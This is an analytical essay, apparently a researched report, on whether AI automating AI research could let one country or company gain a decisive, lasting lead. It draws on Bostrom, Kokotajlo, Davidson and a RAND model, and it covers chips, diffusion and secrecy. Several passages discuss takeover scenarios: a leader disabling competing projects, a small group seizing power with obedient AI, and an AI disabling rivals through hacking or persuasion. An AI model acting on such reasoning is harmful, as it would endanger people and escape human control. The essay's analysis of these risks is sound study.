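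US export policy could also change. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### How much AI research is already automated?

If AI speeds up AI research, American companies may benefit first, because they have the best models and the most chips. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because experiments still have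 to wait for chips.

METR found a larger change at Anthropic in an 11-week study, which Wu (2026) describes in *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升*, a report for the Xinhua news agency. By the end of October, Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks perhaps twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the main cause was probably the company's heavy use of AI in research, not faster growth in the computing used for training. It also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic provided the data voluntarily and could remove material before publication. METR said the company had removed most of the evidence most important to METR's conclusions, so outsiders cannot really check them.

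In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if each improvement is harder to find than the last, because AI might then be doing a lot of useful work just to keep progress steady.

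In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in models' abilities. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This could help China, since algorithms are easier to copy than chip factories, and a training run of that size needs only a small share of the world's AI chips. But Kaplan also thought computing was perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company with more chips can try more ideas, so it may find new algorithms sooner, even if its rivals soon learn them.

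All of this evidence about research comes from American companies, so it cannot show whether Chinese developers are speeding up too. They may well be, since they can use good open-weight models in their own research. One such model, GLM-5.2, reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews. But running thousands of AI research assistants takes many chips, and chips are where China is furthest behind.

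If AI progress sped up in only one country, the change would eventually show in Epoch AI's index, more clearly in points than in months. Suppose China starts six months and 7 points behind, American progress doubles to 28 points a year, and Chinese progress stays at 14. After a year, the lag would grow by half to nine months, while the gap in points would triple to 21.

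## Models of leads when AI automates research

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagines two AI projects six months apart, roughly the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026. The leading project takes a year to get from human-level AI to AI far more capable than any person. When it finishes, the other project is halfway there. Bostrom thinks the leader could then have a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough to take over the world.

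AI systems do not yet do most of the work of developing better AI, so predictions about how automated research would affect leads come from models. In most of these models, faster progress makes a lead of a given length more valuable. The models differ mainly in how quickly followers can copy the leader.

### A six-month lead in a one-year race

In Bostrom's example, the leader takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, after which most further improvement comes from the AI itself. Progress then speeds up so much that the leader finishes just three months later, in month 12, when the follower is still three months from its own crossover.

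The length of the final stage matters more than the length of the whole race, because the leader finishes before the follower reaches the crossover only if its lead is longer than that stage. A four-month lead would be enough in this case. If the final stage took two years, a follower 18 months behind would already have passed the crossover when the leader finished.

According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a transition to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes weeks at most. He expects several projects to go through a slow transition at the same time. In a fast one, the first project would almost certainly finish before another had started. Either outcome is possible in a moderate transition, because he thinks rivals are typically a few months to a few years apart.

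Bostrom also gives an equation for this kind of acceleration. Suppose people put a constant effort H into improving an AI, and this alone doubles its ability every 18 months. Once the AI contributes as well, its ability I follows

growth rate of I = H + I

where the units make I equal to H at the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold increase takes just under 18 months. At 18 months the equation makes ability infinite, but Bostrom expects physical limits to stop the growth first and offers the equation only as an illustration. The table applies it to two projects six months apart and sets ability at the crossover to 1.

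| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 times |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 times |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 8 times |
| just under 18 | 1,000 | 3.8 | about 260 times |

Although the follower is six months behind in every row, the leader's advantage grows very large. If some limit stopped the leader at 1,000, the follower would catch up six months later, so the leader would gain lasting control only if it used those months to stop the follower. Bostrom assumes it could do this by disabling the competing projects.

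Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, pointed out that before the crossover most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A leader would therefore find it hard to pull away in the first nine months, and might lose some of its lead if rivals could use the same outside research.

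In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a small project could dominate everyone else. He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still produce only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive. He also thought governments were more likely to seize the assets of an economically dominant AI company than the company was to seize other people's. He made an exception for a sudden, unexpected change, in which the value of a company's resources might jump from 0.01% of the world's total to 90%.

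The point about size is weaker now that the largest AI companies spend far more than a billion dollars a year, and it never applied to a country that produces a quarter of the world's output. The point about governments is still strong, at least if they notice in time.

### Gradual progress and secret ideas

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a leader could gain a decisive advantage even if progress was gradual. He assumed that AI would be like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought that since the industrial revolution, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could have conquered it. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage.

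In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines the military progress of the twentieth century happening in less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his own argument. He had assumed that a lead in years would survive the speed-up, but such a lead shrinks automatically when both sides draw on the same faster research. He compared the projects to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates under its own power, they stay three seconds apart while the distance between them grows. If a strong tailwind provides most of the acceleration for both, the distance grows only a little and the gap in seconds shrinks.

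In an invented example, the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is a year ahead. Then research speeds up tenfold. Each side now gets 900 ideas a year from published work, and the leader finds another 100 in secret while the rival finds 80. After a year the leader is 120 ideas ahead, but because the rival now gains 980 a year, the leader's lead in time has shrunk to about six weeks.

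Those six weeks are worth about 14 months of progress at the old speed. The leader's advantage is therefore slightly larger than before, but far smaller than the 30 years' worth that Kokotajlo thought decisive. To get that far ahead, the leader would have to do a large share of all research itself and keep the results secret. Kokotajlo still thought this possible, and guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead.

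### A feedback loop in software

A single company could do so much of the research by having its AI do it. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether this could set off a feedback loop in software alone. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, which would then find still better algorithms, so the company would not have to wait for new chip factories.

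AI software has recently been improving fast enough to double what a given set of chips can do about every six months. Eth and Davidson thought that automating research could plausibly make this three to six times as fast, with a doubling every one or two months. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study by Sytsma (2026), uses their figures.

Whether AI research keeps accelerating as AI automates it depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. The first ten doublings would take a little over two years if each took 20% less time than the one before, but 13 years if each took 20% longer, even with AI helping throughout.

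A faster loop would also make a lead of the same length more valuable. If software doubled in quality every two months instead of every six, a six-month lead would make the leader's software eight times as good as the follower's instead of twice as good. In 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving perhaps twice as fast as before, a smaller speed-up than Eth and Davidson's range.

### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

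Davidson also wrote Forethought's essay on whether a country could outgrow the rest of the world, which might give it a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. He argues that countries cannot easily use output to get more workers today, because people take about 20 years to grow up. If AI and robots could do every job, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

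In his simplest model, a country's output at time t is

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. The table shows two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1, with k at 0.01 and time in years.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
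|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 | 100% | 2.0% |

The follower in this table retraces the leader's path exactly 50 years later, so it reaches an output of 2 in year 50 and would reach 4 in year 75. If both countries had grown exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs would have stayed at 2. By keeping the delay fixed, the model assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader in half a century. No large open economy has gone that long without learning from the leader since the industrial revolution.

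Davidson considers four objections, the simplest of which concerns trade. If countries trade freely, each country's growth depends on the output of the whole trading bloc, so a United States with 25% of world output could not outgrow a bloc of all other countries with 75%. To outgrow the rest, a country would need more than half of world output, alone or with its allies. The United States and its allies already have more than half. Davidson thinks AI might take the United States past half by itself, partly because he credits Britain with an eightfold rise in its share of world output, though threefold is a fairer summary.

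No country is self-sufficient. Without ASML, for instance, American chipmakers would have to reinvent its lithography machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. Recovery would take almost 50 years if output doubled every 30 years, but about 19 months if it doubled every year. He concludes that a determined leader might accept the loss, use the threat of it to win a favourable trade deal, or separate its economy gradually.

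This answer works less well if the leader loses more than its rivals do. Fast growth would make the loss short only if the growth continued after a break in trade. American AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan, so a break could damage the industry that was supposed to make the United States grow faster.

Diffusion is the objection that Davidson takes most seriously. A follower can distil the leader's models, hack its computers or take its robots apart. When OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model, it included a graph showing that the model did better when it reasoned for longer. The announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build.

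Ordinary business would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by selling their services abroad. Davidson gives the example of an American AI that instructs workers in a German factory on how to build advanced robots, which can then build the next generation there. Rival American companies would compete for such contracts, so the German factory might keep most of the profit.

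To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that made the country richer. Davidson thinks it might extend the existing controls on AI chips as part of an alliance against authoritarian countries, and that China could lead a similar bloc. A ban might also happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government. Otherwise, he expects a good deal of the technology to spread. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading abroad.

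The last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent for splitting it. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. This is a real problem for an alliance, but much less of one for a single country, whose government can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

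A company could coordinate more easily but would start much smaller. Davidson supposes that one acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots while it is the only company with the best AI. If these doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. But he had estimated that they would double about once a year, and at that rate the company would need to keep its monopoly for almost nine years. He later decided that once a software feedback loop had run its course, the faster rate was more plausible.

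### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

Sytsma builds diffusion into the model instead of adding it afterwards. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that grows through feedback until nothing the follower can realistically do would restore the balance in time. The definition does not require the leader to want domination or to have military superiority.

The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. It measures each gap as the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means the two are level. When there is plenty of hardware and the leader's initial head start has ended, the technology gap x and the deployment gap z change as follows:

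change in x = ax + bz

change in z = cx − dz

Here *b* measures how much a country learns from using AI widely, *c* how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and *d* how fast the deployment gap closes by itself. The most important number is *a*, which is negative if copying closes the technology gap and positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower.

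A positive a is one cause of divergence, and Sytsma compares it to an intelligence explosion. The leader's better AI helps it pull further ahead, which makes its AI better still. With any positive a, the gaps eventually grow for all values of the other parameters within his ranges.

The gaps can also grow when a is negative, through a "development flywheel", if b × c is larger than |a × d|. Suppose both gaps would close by 20% a year if nothing linked them, so that |a × d| is 0.04. The lead disappears if b and c are both 0.1, because their product is 0.01, but grows if they are both 0.3, because their product is 0.09.

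The remaining way for a lead to grow is through hardware. A leader that earns more from AI can buy more chips, use AI more widely, learn more and so earn still more. In this model, a chip shortage slows the leader but can also protect its lead, because the poorer country cannot afford enough chips to catch up.

Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 random combinations of values and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, that would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In his newsletter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he reports that 40% to 60% of runs reached that ratio, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. Of those that did, 96% included self-reinforcing technology. The median time was about 10 years with it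 and 14.5 years without, and some runs took only three years.

About four in five runs diverged, whether the head start was three months or 24, because in the equations the size of a gap never affects whether it grows or shrinks. A longer head start only meant that more runs reached a hundredfold gap in time. If the equations are roughly right, a country's current lead in months is weak evidence of whether that lead will last.

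### Why half of the runs is not an even chance

The 40–60% result reflects the values put into the model more than it predicts the future. Sytsma drew *a* with equal probability from between −0.30 and 0.50. About 62% of that range is above zero, so the choice of range made divergence certain in most runs. The table uses the expected number of draws on each side of zero.

| | Runs | Reached a hundredfold gap | Share |
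|---|---|---|---|
| a above zero (the technology gap feeds itself) | about 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% |
| a below zero (the technology gap closes by itself) | about 1,500 | 82 | 5% |

The overall result therefore depends mostly on how likely one thinks it is that a is positive. Someone who puts that chance at 10% and accepts the rest of the model should expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time. At 25%, they should expect one about 24% of the time. Sytsma chose wide ranges to explore what could happen, and warns against reading the results as forecasts.

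The evidence for the two ends of the range also differs greatly. Past research suggests that technical knowledge loses about 15% of its value a year, so an ordinary value of a would be about −0.15, and a technology gap would halve in just under five years. The upper end comes from Eth and Davidson's figures. Sytsma assumed that research became four times as fast, that software accounted for half of AI quality, and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress stayed out of the follower's reach. The last assumption is a guess about diffusion, which is the point in dispute. If only a tenth stayed out of reach, the upper end would be about 0.2.

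The calculation also introduces a feedback. It multiplies a by the existing gap, so the leader's extra speed grows as it pulls ahead. Automated research might work like that, but Eth and Davidson estimated only how much faster it would be, and their figures alone do not show a feedback.

Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that catch-up might get stronger as the gap widens, in which case the gap would become very large but not infinite. For example, suppose a is 0.5 and the follower also absorbs technology as in the Nelson–Phelps equation, at a speed of 5% a year. The leader's technology then settles at about 37 times the follower's. The lead is still overwhelming, but the follower would grow as fast as the leader.

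Catch-up could also get weaker as the gap grows. Bostrom compares a follower to a racing cyclist, who is sheltered from the wind when riding close behind the leader but not after falling too far back. A country far behind might not understand the leader's methods well enough to copy them, much as stolen reports did little for East Germany's most backward industries. The linear model is a compromise between these two possibilities, and there is little evidence about which is closer to the truth at gaps as large as a hundredfold.

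Sytsma also tested whether a follower could stop the divergence once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest policy restricted the leader's chips, research and investment together. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology but only 12% of those with it. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but this fits the runs without self-reinforcing technology less well. In those runs, the weakest version of the same policy, introduced at the same time, worked only 30% of the time.

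The model leaves out other countries and alliances, and it assumes that AI can do every job a person can and always does what its owners want. It also keeps every parameter constant for 20 years, which is implausible if AI is transforming the economy. Its most useful result is probably the list of routes, because each route involves something measurable, such as the share of AI income that a country reinvests in chips.

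### Fewer people to leak, better tools for copying

People carried many of the secrets whose loss eroded past leads, including Samuel Slater's knowledge of cotton machinery and Klaus Fuchs's knowledge of the bomb's design. Bostrom expects an AI project to have fewer people who could leak its secrets. AI systems that share their project's goals would not resent their employer, take a bribe or leave for a rival. If a few dozen people supervised work that once took thousands, a government could also watch them much more closely.

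Kokotajlo added that secrets would not leak 10 or 100 times faster just because research sped up that much. Suppose a rival always needs six months to steal or work out a new method. If the leader's software doubles in quality every six months, the method is one doubling out of date by the time the rival has it. If the software doubles in quality every month, the method is six doublings out of date, and the leader's software is 64 times as good as it was when the method was new.

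But the rival would have AI too. It could use thousands of AI researchers to study the leader's products, test guesses about how they work, and look for weaknesses in the leader's computer security. If this also made copying six times as fast, the rival would need only one month, and the leader's advantage would be back to a factor of two. In the Nelson–Phelps model, the long-run advantage likewise depends only on the speed of progress relative to the speed of copying.

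A single theft of model weights could also do far more damage than in the past, because it would give the rival the leader's automated researchers as well as its product.

Secrecy also conflicts with the other sources of a lead. A company that keeps its best model in the laboratory gives rivals nothing to distil, but it earns no money from the model and learns nothing from customers. RAND's flywheel and hardware routes both require wide use. A leader could compromise by selling an older model and keeping the newest for research, but rivals could then distil the older one.

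AI seems likely to speed up copying a good deal, though perhaps less than it speeds up research. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones while both sides used AI to help, but the leading companies have so far sold most of their best models and might stop.

### Chips, experiments and factories

AI researchers still have to run experiments, which take time on chips. If waiting for experiments takes up a third of research time, doing everything else instantly makes progress only three times as fast. A sixfold speed-up requires waiting to take up no more than a sixth of that time. Eth and Davidson's range therefore holds only if AI researchers could get by with fewer or smaller experiments, or if experiments were never the main constraint.

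New hardware would arrive slowly by comparison. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and about 1 to 5.5 years for data centres. In a race as short as Bostrom's, neither side could finish a chip factory it had not already started. Both would have roughly the same chips throughout the race as they had at the beginning, which would favour whichever country had more. The United States currently has far more.

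Physical limits would also delay the benefits of winning. A laboratory with far better AI could attack computer networks immediately, but it would need factories to make new weapons in large numbers. If those took two years to build, a six-month lead in software might end before the leader gained much from it. This is reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive by itself, and it makes Aschenbrenner's one to three years more plausible than Bostrom's six months. The exception would be an AI that could disable rivals through hacking or persuasion, without new hardware.

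### When software stops improving

No feedback loop can go on forever, because there is presumably some best way to use a given set of chips. As the leader approaches that limit, its progress slows while the follower keeps going. If the follower has stayed six months behind, it reaches the same limit six months later, and the leader's software advantage disappears, although the leader may still have more chips.

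Davidson accepts that the same would happen to whole economies. A leader with 90% of world output would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and the others would catch up. But he thinks the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. Most of these are in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that took 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead would still have them after its rivals had caught up in technology.

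That would take a large space industry, though, and factories and robots that double every year would need a decade to grow a thousandfold. The leader would have to stay ahead throughout that time, or at least stop its rivals from launching their own rockets. A six-month software lead would be far too short unless it first produced a much longer industrial lead.
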